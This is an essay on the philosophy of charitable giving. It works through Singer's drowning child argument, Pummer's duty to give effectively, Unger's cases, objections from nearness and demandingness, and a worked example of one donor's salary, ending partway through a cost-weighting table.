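# The Case for Giving to the Most Cost-Effective Charity

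## Whether to give, how much, and where

For several decades, philosophers writing about the ethics of giving argued mainly about whether affluent people have a duty to help the very poor, and how large a sacrifice that duty can demand. More recently they have turned to the choice between charities, because charities differ greatly in what they achieve with the same sum. In *Many of us can save a child's life*, Our World in Data describes this variation as immense. Some philosophers conclude from this that donors should give where their money saves the most lives or, more broadly, does the most good per dollar.

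A donor who hears that conclusion may be asking whether they must give to charity at all, how much they must give, or which charity should get the money. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone who gives a tenth of their income out of religious duty may think the choice of charity is entirely up to them, while someone who thinks nobody has to give anything may still think that those who do give should choose with care. Theron Pummer separates these questions in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016). Pummer grants for the sake of argument that it is not wrong to refuse to give more, then investigates whether it can still be wrong to refuse to give better. Many people assume that if a person may keep a sum of money, they may also give it to any charity they like. By Pummer's informal count, about half of the three hundred or more people who heard this assumption,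 including philosophers, found it plausible.

Philosophers disagree about whether people must give, how much, and where. Bernard Gert held that beneficence, or acting for the good of others, is an ideal and not a general duty. *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his view that morality forbids people to cause harm but does not oblige them to help, unless they hold a role, such as doctor, that carries its own duties. Most moral philosophers think people also have some duty to help.

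In *Being right on the money*, Hilary Greaves contrasts demanding and permissive answers to the questions of how much to give and where. A maximising utilitarian, who thinks people must always produce the greatest total well-being, would demand that people keep giving until they are as poor as the world's poorest, and give only to the most cost-effective charities. A permissive view might ask for 10 per cent of income, given to any charity that is at least moderately cost-effective compared with others working on the same problem. Greaves thinks many in the effective altruism movement are permissive about the amount but demanding about where it goes. This makes sense as a way to persuade donors, since switching charities is usually a much smaller sacrifice than giving more, but Greaves warns that good marketing is no guide to moral truth.

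### Measuring what a gift does

Cost-effectiveness is the good a charity does per dollar. A charity that prevents a death for every $5,000 it spends is twice as cost-effective as one that needs $10,000.

A donor needs to know a charity's marginal effect, which is the difference the next dollar makes, but published figures are often averages. A clinic may have prevented a death for every $5,000 it has spent so far, yet have no more nurses to hire, so that another donation would achieve almost nothing. In *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer (2020) therefore count only what a gift brings about that would not have happened otherwise. Pummer's 2016 argument depends on large differences between charities' averages generally carrying over to individual donations, an assumption Pummer concedes is debatable.

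Not every charity prevents deaths, so health economists also count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. The World Health Organization, in *The Global Health Observatory*, defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. The total for a disease is the years people lose by dying early plus the years of healthy life they lose to disability. Suppose a person lives for ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of full health, and then dies thirty years early. That person loses two years to the illness and thirty to the early death, a total of 32 DALYs. With a common unit, an evaluator can compare a charity that treats blindness with one that prevents malaria.

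### Duties, options and ideals

Consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if another available act would have had a better outcome. A consequentialist will think it wrong to spend $5,000 on a holiday if giving the money away would have done more good overall. Non-consequentialists agree that outcomes matter, but think that other things, such as rights, personal ties and how much the person acting must sacrifice, also help determine what is right. Berkey's *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* gives the example of believing that you ought not to steal from a wealthy neighbour to have more to donate.

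Most non-consequentialists also believe in moral options, which are permissions not to do what would be impartially best, that is, best when everyone's interests count equally. Pummer traces such permissions to cost, which he takes to include setbacks to a person's projects and relationships as well as to their own well-being. You may decline to save a drowning child if it would mean losing both legs, but not if it would only muddy your shoes.

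Someone who has such an option and does the better thing anyway performs a supererogatory act, one that is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. The classic example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, comes from a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), that article began the discussion of the idea in non-religious ethics.

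An imperfect duty is a real duty, though it is easy to confuse with supererogation. It requires a person to adopt an end, such as helping others, but leaves latitude over when, whom and how much to help. A person with this duty might teach adults to read one year and give to a food bank the next, but may not go through life indifferent to everyone. Kant thought of beneficence this way and held that nobody can say in the abstract how far it extends. Anyone who takes giving to be an imperfect duty has a ready reason to resist being told where to give, because latitude over whom to help seems to come with the duty.

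### One donor and three choices

Suppose a donor has $5,000. They can keep it, give it to charity A, which prevents one death per $100,000, or give it to charity B, which prevents one death per $5,000. Suppose also that these figures hold for additional donations, that the charities do nothing else of importance, and that the donor has no personal tie to either. Giving the $5,000 to B prevents one death, while it would take twenty such gifts to A to prevent one. The figure for A is invented, but the figure for B is close to a real estimate. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life through the malaria nets it funded in 2022–2024 at $5,500.

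The thesis that donors should give where their money does the most good has three versions. The weakest, the comparative claim, is only that giving to the more cost-effective charity is better. The next, the efficiency duty, is that anyone who gives must give where the gift does the most good. The strongest, the demanding claim, adds that people must give a great deal.

| | Keep the $5,000 | Give it to A | Give it to B |
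|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 0 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Comparative claim | Worst of the three, perhaps not wrong | Better, perhaps not wrong | Best |
| Efficiency duty | Not wrong, if the donor is free not to give | Wrong | Not wrong, and supererogatory |
| Demanding claim | Wrong | Wrong | The donor must do this, and probably give more |

The comparative claim only ranks the three options. Someone who accepts only this claim can think that the donor may choose any of them, and that the donor who picks A has merely done less good than they could have. Even this claim can be disputed, since John Taurek and some later philosophers have questioned whether the number of people saved should count at all.

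The oddest result in the table is that, under the efficiency duty, a donor who gives to A acts wrongly and a donor who keeps the money does not, even though the gift to A does more good. Pummer accepts this because giving to A means refusing to do something much better at no extra cost. In Pummer's terms, the duty is conditional. The donor need not give to either charity, but must choose B if they give to one of them.

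Pummer's argument covers only cases where one gift does much less good than another and the better gift requires no greater sacrifice from the donor, or only a slightly greater one. This is narrower than the slogan "give where it does most good". Pummer also allows that there may be no single best charity, only a top set of charities too hard to rank against one another. These qualifications hardly matter with A and B, since B does twenty times as much good and the donor cares equally about both, but they matter a good deal for a donor whose mother died of the disease that A treats.

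The demanding claim goes back to Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which argues that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty rather than optional generosity, and that within this limit "we ought to be preventing as much suffering as we can." Keeping the money for a luxury therefore violates the principle. Giving it to A does too, because the donor could have prevented twenty times as many deaths by giving the same amount to B. Giving this $5,000 to B satisfies the principle, but the donor then faces the same question about the next $5,000.

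A limited duty to give falls between the efficiency duty and the demanding claim, and many people probably believe in something like it. Suppose everyone with a comfortable income must give a tenth of it each year. Whether our donor may keep the $5,000 then depends on what they have already given. If they have given nothing, keeping it may well be wrong. If they have already given their tenth, they may keep it, and the dispute over the efficiency duty arises again for that sum.

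### From Singer to the efficiency duty

Singer wrote the 1972 paper in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal, and it shaped the debate for decades. Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) defended a similarly demanding conclusion using many new imagined cases. The choice between charities became prominent once people began to measure charities seriously. GiveWell, a nonprofit that estimates how much good charities do with additional money, was founded in 2007 and directed about $427 million in 2025 to programmes it judged cost-effective. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to the organisations they believe most cost-effective, followed in 2009. In December 2011 seventeen people involved in founding a new umbrella organisation voted to call it the Centre for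 Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name. By then Derek Parfit and Shelly Kagan had made claims like the efficiency duty about imagined rescues, but had not applied them to donations. Pummer did so in 2016, and notes that Ulla Wessels and Tina Rulli had independently reached similar accounts of conditional duties. Most of the literature on the efficiency duty has appeared since.

### Effective altruism is a separate matter

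The best-known definition of the movement separates it from the thesis, though people often treat them as one thing because they grew up together. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, defines effective altruism as the intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of resources can do the most good, and the practical project of using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" tentatively means well-being, with everyone's counted equally. Neither project is a claim about what anyone must do. MacAskill considered including a duty to make sacrifices, and also a conditional duty much like the efficiency duty, but left both out.

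MacAskill left claims about duty out of his definition of effective altruism partly because the movement's leaders did not want them. In a 2015 survey, 80 per cent of the leaders opposed including any duty to sacrifice, and 70 per cent thought the definition should make no moral claims. Ordinary members lean more towards duty. When a 2017 survey asked 1,843 of them to choose, 56.5 per cent described effective altruism as a "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7 per cent as an "opportunity". MacAskill treats these figures as only suggestive because the respondents chose whether to take part. He also wanted the project to be open to people with very different moral views, some of whom a claim about duty would turn away.

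Singer has described effective altruism differently, writing that "living a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can." Berkey also thinks MacAskill's account leaves out something essential. Effective altruists criticise well-off people who spend everything on luxuries, and donors who prefer the local opera house to the global poor. Berkey argues that these criticisms make sense only if the movement holds that well-off people have some unconditional duty to give, though its members may disagree about how large that duty is. This seems right as a description of how members talk, but an argument about what a movement stands for does not show whether the donor with $5,000 has such a duty.

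That donor can accept or reject any of the three claims without joining the movement. MacAskill and Pummer point out that people such as the ancient Chinese philosopher Mozi were trying to find out how to do the most good millennia before the movement existed. Someone can also join without accepting all three claims. For example, a member who sees giving as an opportunity can spend years comparing charities while believing that nobody has a duty to give to any of them.

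Criticisms of the movement therefore do not automatically count against the thesis. According to MacAskill, the most common criticism is that the movement neglects political change, which might relieve more misery than charity does. If the critics are right, the donor has misidentified charity B and should perhaps give the $5,000 to a political campaign.

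## The drowning child: is giving a duty?

The refugee crisis in East Bengal shocked many people in the West. The musicians George Harrison and Ravi Shankar responded with the Concert for Bangladesh, which started the tradition of large benefit concerts, according to Devpolicy's *Peter Singer’s effective altruism* (2016). Peter Singer, then a philosophy lecturer at Oxford, responded with an essay about what people in rich countries owed the refugees.

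Singer began with the sums involved (full text in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*). Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost about £464 million. The world had so far given about £65 million, enough for roughly seven weeks. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, but its share of the unrecoverable cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had passed £275 million. India, where the refugees were living in camps, would have to let them starve or feed them with money meant for its own development, in which case more Indians would starve later. India then went to war so that the refugees could return home, and Singer added a footnote saying that this did not affect his argument.

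Many people would call this shortfall a pity and admire anyone who helped fill it. Singer concluded that well-off people who gave nothing were doing wrong.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they have too little food, no shelter or no medical treatment.
2. People ought to prevent bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
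3. People in affluent countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, without a comparable sacrifice.
4. So they ought to give.

Singer is a utilitarian, but the study guide *Peter Singer’s ‘Famine, Affluence, and Morality’* explains that a person who rejects utilitarianism can accept every premise. Singer doesn't defend premise 1, and tells readers who disagree with it that they need not read on. Premise 3 is about what aid achieves, and critics doubt that aid works as simply as wading into a pond. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns premise 2, which Singer states in a strong and a moderate form.

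In the strong principle, listed above, a sacrifice is "comparable" if it involves causing something else just as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote some equally important good. The principle therefore requires people to give up anything that matters less than what they could prevent, but not to let their own child starve to feed someone else's, or to kill one person to save another. Singer accepts that this probably means giving until another pound would cause the donor and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them nearly as poor as a Bengali refugee.

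Under the moderate principle, people must prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing "anything morally significant". Compared with the strong principle, this duty covers only worse evils, and a smaller sacrifice cancels it. Someone who would have to sell the family home to help can plausibly refuse, because losing a home is morally significant even if it is far less bad than a death, but someone who buys a new coat only to look well dressed has no such excuse. Singer thinks the strong principle is correct, and offers the moderate one to show that even a principle few people would deny requires a great change in how they live. If everyone followed it, Singer says, the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. Whether a true moral principle could be that demanding is a separate dispute.

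### What the pond proves

The drowning child example takes up only a few lines of the paper. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. They ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death would be very bad.

Singer presents the drowning child case as an application of the moderate principle, but it also gives readers a reason to believe the principle. In an outline for students, Pomona College describes the reasoning as an inference to the best explanation. The passer-by obviously must save the child, the principle explains why, and this is evidence that the principle is true. Anyone who accepts the principle must then accept what it implies about famine.

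The pond case supports a principle only to the extent that the principle explains why we must save the child, and there are other explanations. Perhaps people must rescue those they come across, or must help in sudden emergencies, and neither rule would require anyone to send money to Bengal. The case also gives little support to the strong principle, because the rescuer only gets their clothes dirty. It cannot show that they would have to act if doing so harmed their health. The moderate principle, on the other hand, may require too little, as an example in Pomona's outline suggests. Suppose saving the child means breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Breaking a promise is morally significant, so the moderate principle would seem to let the passer-by keep the appointment and leave the child to drown, which is absurd.

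The study guide gets around this by defining "significant" as weighty, which excludes trivial interests and minor promises even though they count for something. That handles the lunch case, but someone must then decide which interests are weighty.

The pond case does seem to rule out the view that our only duty is to do no harm. The passer-by did not push the child in, and walking on would leave the child no worse off than if the passer-by had never come that way. On this view, then, the passer-by may sit down and watch the child drown, which hardly anyone can believe. So people have some duty to help strangers when helping requires little sacrifice, but it is an open question how far that duty extends beyond the pond.

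Singer thinks the duty to give extends far enough to upset the ordinary distinction between duty and charity. Relief organisations thank donors for their generosity, and people don't usually feel ashamed of buying a new car instead of giving. Singer thinks it is wrong not to give that money away, so giving it is required rather than generous. He allows that some acts may still be good without being required, such as making people who are already happy happier, and leaves open where the line should fall.

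Singer also considers why most people disagree. J. O. Urmson had suggested that we reserve the word "duty" for rules people must follow to live together. A society falls apart if its members kill and rob each other, but not if they ignore a famine abroad. Singer accepts that this may explain the ordinary view but denies that it justifies it, since morality requires people to look beyond their own society. To show that his conclusion would not have seemed strange in every age, Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

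### Distance and other helpers

The principle, even in its moderate form, applies regardless of distance. Singer argues that a neighbour's child ten yards away and an unknown Bengali ten thousand miles away have the same claim on someone able to help either of them, because anyone who accepts that morality is impartial cannot discount a person merely for being far away. Distance used to matter for a practical reason, since people could judge a neighbour's needs but not those of a stranger in India. By 1971, Singer thought, relief organisations could post expert observers in famine-prone areas and direct aid to a refugee almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on their own block.

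The study guide supports this with a variation on the pond. Imagine the pond is in another country, and you can save the child by pressing a button, which costs you some money. It seems clear that you would have to press it. But distance also keeps suffering out of sight, and much of the later argument is about how to separate the effect of being far away from the effect of not seeing the suffering.

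Singer's principle also applies equally whether you are the only person who can help or one of millions. If several people are standing around the pond watching the child drown, their presence does not excuse you from wading in, though you may feel less ashamed of doing nothing when everyone else is doing nothing too. Singer calls the view that numbers lessen your obligation "an ideal excuse for inactivity", since nearly everyone is involved in the world's largest problems.

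There is a more careful argument that numbers matter. Suppose the Bengal Relief Fund could pay for all the refugees' food, shelter and medical care if everyone as well off as I am gave £5. Nothing about me makes my share larger than theirs. So it seems I owe only £5.

Singer accepts both premises but says the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about what would happen if everyone gave £5, so the premises show only that I would owe no more than £5 if everyone gave it. About £399 million was still missing, and it would take some 80 million donors giving £5 each to supply it. Most of them won't give, so a person who gives more than £5 will prevent suffering that would otherwise continue.

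This reply seems to lead to a paradox. If very few people are likely to give, each person ought to give as much as they can. But if they all do so, the fund will receive more than the refugees need, and some of the sacrifice will be wasted. It then seems that the result would be better if everyone did a little less than their duty. Singer answers that a person's duty depends partly on what others have given or will predictably give. Later givers can see how much is still needed and owe no more than that. Waste occurs only if people give at the same time without expecting each other to, and so act on a mistake about the facts. The result can therefore be bad if everyone does what they *reasonably believe* they ought to do, but not if everyone does what they *really* ought to do.

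The idea of a fair share survives this in a weaker form. In another of the study guide's cases, four children are drowning and four adults are present. You save one child, another adult is on the way to saving two, and the other two adults just watch. Your one rescue would have been enough if everyone had done the same, but it would surely be wrong to let the last child drown. It is unfair that you have to do more because others did nothing, but leaving the child in the water is far more unfair to the child. A defender of fair shares could still say that making up for other people's failures is a weaker duty than doing one's own part, and that it requires less sacrifice. The case doesn't refute that, because a second rescue from a shallow pond requires almost no sacrifice.

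### What counts as significant

Singer later added a postscript, which Giving What We Can reprints. Most of its philosophical part is a reply to John Arthur. In *Rights and the Duty to Bring Aid*, Arthur had argued that the moderate principle implies little or no duty to help anyone, because so much depends on what counts as morally significant. Suppose a man thinks dressing fashionably is an important part of his life. By his own standards, giving up the new coat would be a significant sacrifice, so the moderate principle lets him buy it.

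Singer concedes much of this. Saying what is morally significant would take a complete ethical theory, and the paper was meant to persuade people who hold different theories, so Singer let readers supply their own account. This works with anyone who agrees that fashionable clothes don't really matter, but Singer agrees with Arthur that somebody could take the opposite view "without being obviously irrational". Singer still thinks that most people, if candid, will admit to spending considerable sums on things that have no moral significance by their own standards, and the moderate principle imposes a real duty on those people. But Singer now judges the principle too weak, because it makes the duty too easy to avoid.

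The study guide suggests asking the man whether he would let a child drown to keep his designer clothes, which is a better test than relying on his candour. If he would not, he learns that the clothes matter less to him than he thought. The pond is probably most useful in the argument as a way for people to check their claims about what is significant, and it is harder to cheat than a general question about values. But it only works for people who already accept that the choice at the pond resembles the choice to give.

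Arthur also held that people may give greater weight to their own interests just because those interests are their own. This objection threatens the strong principle as well. Singer replies that the idea of a moral judgment itself includes some impartiality. He accepts that it may normally be best if each of us is mainly responsible for running our own life, but only because societies work better that way, and he thinks such rules don't apply in the face of an evil as extreme as starvation.

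Arthur has the stronger case on this point. A rule that lets *everyone* give some extra weight to their own interests treats all people alike, so accepting it is compatible with the impartiality that moral judgment seems to require. Singer needs the more controversial claim that each agent must count their own interests for no more than a stranger's. Most non-consequentialists reject that claim because they believe in moral options. They can still accept a duty to give, because permission to put yourself first to some degree doesn't extend to letting a child die to save a coat.

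In the postscript, Singer also addresses where to give. Some readers had taken the paper to be about sending food. He calls this "quite mistaken", says that development aid is usually the better long-term investment, and adds that aid "should be of whatever type is most effective". The 1972 paper had already made this point in answer to the objection that famine relief only postpones starvation while populations keep growing. Singer replied that those who believe this should pay for population control instead, since they still have a duty to prevent starvation.

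Nobody in 1972 was ranking charities by deaths prevented per dollar, but Singer's principle already counted against giving to an ineffective one. In the postscript, the same reasoning led Singer to the harsher conclusion that there is a serious case for refusing aid to countries that take no steps to slow their population growth, because nobody is obliged to give aid that is unlikely to reduce starvation. A rule that sends aid where it works best can also take it away from people who are in great need but harder to help.

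### How the pond became famous

The pond soon became better known than the paper. In the version Singer later used in *Practical Ethics*, the passer-by is on the way to give a lecture and will have to cancel it or find dry clothes. In many retellings the rescuer ruins a pair of expensive shoes, and the study guide mentions a suit that costs several thousand dollars to replace. These rescues cost far more than getting a little muddy, which makes the comparison with giving more accurate, because careful estimates of the cost of saving a life by donating have also risen.

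David Edmonds, a philosopher and former BBC journalist, tells the story of the thought experiment in *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025). Neri calls the book "the biography of an idea" in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*. In an interview with Philosophy News, Edmonds discusses its links with effective altruism and Derek Parfit's philosophy. Singer's essay inspired Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to set up Giving What We Can.

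Edmonds also covers critics of the pond thought experiment. According to New Books Network's *David Edmonds, "Death in a Shallow Pond"*, some think it is unrealistic and even counterproductive, because it draws attention away from the causes of poverty and so helps poverty persist. Edmonds concludes that it still has the power to shape how people live. According to BJGP Life's *Death in a Shallow Pond*, he thinks the basic difficulty is that meeting the pond's standard would take more than almost all of us are prepared to deliver. The theologian Robin Gill, reviewing the book for the *Church Times*, objects that it neglects the religious background. He points out that the Sermon on the Mount tells people to give anonymously, and that many Christians give away a tenth of their income without advertising it.

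The complaint about the causes of poverty doesn't count against Singer's principle. If fighting those causes would prevent more suffering, the principle requires people to fight them, just as it would require someone who believes in population control to support it. The complaint does count against using the pond to illustrate what helping involves, because a child in a pond needs only one strong adult for a minute.

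### The sedan and the envelope

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, accepts Singer's conclusion but thinks the argument for it is inconclusive. Unger thinks people feel just as sure that there is nothing wrong with throwing away a charity's letter as they do about the pond. They can therefore keep both intuitions and reject the general principle that would force them to choose. Unger says this stand-off had lasted for years.

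Unger compares two cases. In the Envelope, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100. You correctly believe that if you don't send it, over thirty more children will soon die. You throw the letter away. In the Vintage Sedan, you have restored an old Mercedes, your one luxury, to mint condition. On a country road you meet a man who badly cut his leg on barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. His life is in no immediate danger, but he will probably lose the leg unless you drive him fifty miles to a hospital. His blood would ruin your leather seats, and restoring them would cost over $5,000. You drive away, and he loses the leg.

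Nearly everyone says that driving away is seriously wrong and that throwing away the letter is not wrong at all. Yet the obvious differences between the cases all make driving away easier to justify. Helping the man costs over fifty times as much and saves one person's leg, while answering the letter would save the lives of more than thirty small children. The man was also largely responsible for his own trouble, which he got into by trespassing, while the children did nothing to cause theirs. Unger also asks readers to assume that neither case has other bad consequences and that your only motive in both is to keep what you own.

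Unger then looks for a difference that could justify the contrast. The candidates include physical distance, the presence of other possible helpers, the thought that governments should act, and the difference between an emergency and a chronic horror, but Unger finds that none of them, alone or combined, carries enough moral weight. Unger thinks the best explanation of our reactions is psychological. The wounded man's need is *salient*, meaning it seizes and holds our attention, while the children's need is not. A need can be visible without being salient. Passers-by can clearly see a shabby person lying in a gloomy New York street and still pay no attention, whereas a well-dressed man in trouble on a country lane is hard to ignore.

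If Unger is right that the two verdicts cannot both stand, a reader could restore consistency by deciding that it is fine to leave the wounded man too, and Unger admits that logic alone can't settle which verdict to give up. But almost nobody can accept that it is fine to leave the man, or to walk past the pond. It is much easier to believe that we overlook people we never see. The wounded man's need would be just as great if nobody noticed him, and his screams only make you aware of it.

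Unger compares the person who discards the letter with an ordinary slaveholder in the old South, who would have known at once that it was wrong to punch a stranger unconscious but saw nothing wrong with owning slaves, because the people around him owned them too. An abolitionist could have shown him, one difference at a time, that slaveholding was worse than the punch. The comparison shows that a practice can seem innocent to decent people and still be very wrong, though it doesn't prove that discarding the letter is wrong. Our relaxed reaction to the Envelope is therefore weak evidence that the act is permissible.

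Unger's cost figures are out of date. He estimates that $100 saves thirty children, or about $3 a life, which is twenty times the price of a 15-cent packet of rehydration salts. He says the exact cost doesn't matter morally, but it does affect his comparison. GiveWell's average for recent malaria nets is about $5,500 a life, roughly what it cost to restore the seats, before allowing for inflation since 1996. The choice is then between spending about $5,000 to save a trespasser's leg and about $5,500 to save one child's life. The child still seems to have at least as strong a claim, but the contrast is much weaker than Unger made it.

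Our different reactions may also be partly right, if they are reactions to the person and not to the act. The study guide suggests that we blame people for how little they care. Walking past a drowning child shows a shocking lack of concern, whereas throwing away a charity's letter takes only ordinary inattention. So the passer-by deserves more blame, even if the reason to help was just as strong in both cases. A defender of Singer can therefore agree that people who don't donate are not monsters, while holding that they make a serious moral mistake.

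In the book's last chapter, Unger tries to reconcile the two reactions in a different way, by arguing that the meaning of words like "wrong" shifts with context. On this view, it is true in a strict discussion to say that throwing away the letter is wrong, but in everyday talk it can be true to say that it isn't. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, objects that it then seems perfectly correct, in a normal conversation, to say that we have no obligations to distant children, which undermines what Unger insists on in the first six chapters. Feldman considers several ways out and argues that they all fail. The objection is good, but a reader can reject the final chapter and still accept the comparison of the cases.

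Singer welcomed the book, describing it in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* as partly an attempt to tighten the 1972 argument, and as the most serious challenge yet to the view that we must test moral theories against our intuitions. This is somewhat awkward, since the pond case persuades people by appealing to an intuition. Unger's position is easier to defend than a general distrust of intuitions, because he gives a reason to trust some reactions to cases and discount others.

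### Emergencies and nearness

One reply to Unger is that emergencies have their own rules. The study guide attributes a version of this reply to Sterri and Moen, who explain the duty to rescue as a kind of informal insurance. Anyone might one day fall into a pond, so everyone gains if people generally rescue each other from sudden, rare dangers. Chronic poverty on another continent falls outside the arrangement because the people there cannot return the favour.

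The insurance model gives emergencies a principled basis, but it wrongly implies that we have no duty to rescue infants and severely disabled people, who can't return the favour. It also gives the wrong reason for acting, because we save a drowning child for the child's sake. Imagine robots that care only about collecting paperclips and sometimes drop them in puddles. If the robots would free us from railway tracks in return, the model would give us the same kind of reason to fetch a paperclip out of a puddle as to save the child.

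Frances Kamm, a leading defender of the idea that nearness itself matters, discussed Unger's book at length in *Rescue and Harm* (1999). Kamm compares cases that differ only in distance. In one, a child is drowning near you, and only you can save the child, by paying into a machine that scoops the child out. In the other, the child is far away. Kamm thinks the duty is somewhat stronger when the child is near, because what is close to people "looms larger" from the point of view from which they act. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, Kamm holds that morality allows people to act from that perspective, and that those who do so acquire strong duties to help the people near them.

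According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm also argues that anyone who says distance is irrelevant must reject a whole range of common judgments. For example, most people think that a person has a special responsibility to deal with a threat that is close to them or to something they control. Suppose a stranger is drowning beside your boat, which you can steer by remote control from another country. You seem to have more responsibility for the rescue than someone equally far away whose boat is moored elsewhere, even if both boats could get there in time.

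A follower of Unger will suspect that salience is influencing our judgments again, since a child drowning nearby is hard to ignore even when you help by putting money into a machine. Kamm's cases are designed to hold other things equal, but readers will find it very hard to imagine a nearby child and a distant one equally vividly. I think this leaves real doubt about whether nearness matters.

Even if Kamm is right that the duty to the distant child is weaker, it may still be strong. She and the defenders of the study guide's button case can agree that you must pay for the distant rescue. Nearness would have to count for a great deal to make saving a leg on a country road matter more than saving a life abroad. Nearness also doesn't help a donor choose between two charities that both work thousands of miles away, though someone who prefers a food bank in their own town might appeal to it.

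In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer agrees with Singer about distance. He compares Pond, where you can rescue one person at a cost of $6,000, with Charity, where you can save a life by donating. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer argues that none of the differences between nearby and distant rescues, including distance, salience and whether you are the only person who can help, is morally relevant. So they cannot make it wrong to refuse in Pond but permissible to refuse in Charity.

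Pummer's argument is a reason to judge the pond rescue and the donation alike, but it doesn't establish that either is a duty. Someone who thinks nobody has to spend $6,000 to rescue a stranger from a pond can say the same about a $6,000 donation, and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind. Someone who would condemn a well-off passer-by for keeping the $6,000 while a child drowned has to condemn a well-off person who keeps it when a donation would save a life, unless nearness matters as much as their differing reactions suggest.

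## A drowning child every day: how much is required?

A well-off person who agrees that they must give about $6,000 to save a child will face the same choice again after giving it, because another child needs the same help and the reason for giving still applies. Peter Singer follows this reasoning in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), supposing for simplicity that $200 saves a life. Someone who has just given $200 has done something really good and given up only some clothes they didn't need. But by Singer's reasoning they shouldn't celebrate with champagne or a trip to the cinema, because that money, added to a few other savings, would save a second child. He concludes that they must keep giving until another gift would sacrifice something nearly as important as a child's life, such as an adequate education for their own children.

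### The sum for one salary

An accountant lives alone, earns $80,000 a year and takes home $60,000 after tax. Suppose that each $5,500 she gives to a malaria charity saves a life, which is roughly GiveWell's average, and ignore any tax relief on her gifts. One gift leaves her $54,500. She can live well on that, so if the pond case creates any duty to donate, she must make this gift. But another child will die without the next $5,500, and she can still live comfortably on the remaining $49,000. After six gifts she has given $33,000 and has $27,000 left for the year. She now probably shares a flat, drives an old car and doesn't go abroad on holiday. A seventh gift would leave her $21,500, but she would still lose far less than the child who would otherwise die. If she makes six gifts every year for forty years, she will give $1.32 million and save 240 lives.

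Since each gift saves a life, Singer's strong principle would require her to keep giving until she was close to destitute. In practice she would have to stop sooner, because she needs to keep her job. If she can't afford to travel to work, or falls ill in a cold flat, she will have less to give next year, so under the principle she should keep more. Singer made the same point about countries in 1972. A country that gave away 40 per cent of its national product might slow its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25 per cent.

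The moderate principle, which exempts any morally significant sacrifice, seems to let her stop giving much earlier, but that depends on how she applies it. No single concert, dinner out or train fare to see a friend is significant when the alternative is a child's death, but a life without any of these is a serious loss. If she considers her purchases one at a time, she may have to give up all of them, a loss the principle would not require if she considered them together.

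A few people have come close to living this way. Singer describes Zell Kravinsky, who made about $45 million from property by his mid-forties. Kravinsky set up trust funds for his wife and children and gave nearly all the rest to charity, keeping a modest family home and about $80,000 in stocks and cash. Then he gave a kidney to a stranger. He put the risk of dying from the operation at about 1 in 4,000, and argued that anyone who keeps a spare kidney while someone dies for lack of one values their own life 4,000 times more than the stranger's. His wife objected that one of their children might need the kidney one day.

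Paul Farmer, a doctor who co-founded the medical charity Partners in Health, gave it his salary and a $220,000 prize. He spent much of his time away from his wife and daughter, driven by the thought that "If I don't work this hard, someone will die who doesn't have to." Kravinsky and Farmer show that a person can give far more than almost anyone does, but their families bore part of the sacrifice without choosing it.

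Many people raise the demandingness objection, that a principle with these results must be false. But Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), points out that finding a conclusion absurd doesn't refute the argument for it. Singer built his argument from premises he thinks his readers already accept, and it is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false and why.

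### Projects of one's own

Bernard Williams answers that people's own projects matter to them in a way that adding up benefits ignores. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel (2007) summarises the complaint that consequentialism threatens our integrity because it requires us to step aside from our most central projects whenever other people's interests add up to more. By "integrity" Williams meant the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions. Suppose the accountant has spent twenty years building up a youth orchestra. On Williams's view, she can't still be the person who cares about the orchestra if she treats it as one source of satisfaction among millions, to be dropped whenever dropping it would do more good.

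This gives her a reason to keep paying for the orchestra, but much less reason to keep her holidays or her new car, unless she organises her life around those too. Most of what well-off people could give away isn't going to projects of this kind, so someone who accepts everything Williams says may still have to give a great deal. The appeal to projects also sets no limit on how many lives someone may leave unsaved in order to pursue one.

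Samuel Scheffler proposed a rule that could answer how much is required. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, he suggested that people may multiply their own interests by some number greater than one before comparing them with everyone else's, and then act on the weighted total.

Suppose, in invented units, that saving a child is worth 1,000 units and the accountant's first gift makes her 5 units worse off. Assume that losing a given share of her income is equally bad for her whatever her income is, a common simplification in economics. The harm a gift does her then rises with the logarithm of her income before the gift divided by her income after it, so each gift harms her more than the last.

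| Gift in the year | Income left | Cost to her | Cost with a weight of 100 | Cost with a weight of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $54,500 | 5.0 | 500 | 750 |
| 2 | $49,000 | 5.5 | 550 | 830 |
| 3 | $43,500 | 6.2 | 620 | 930 |
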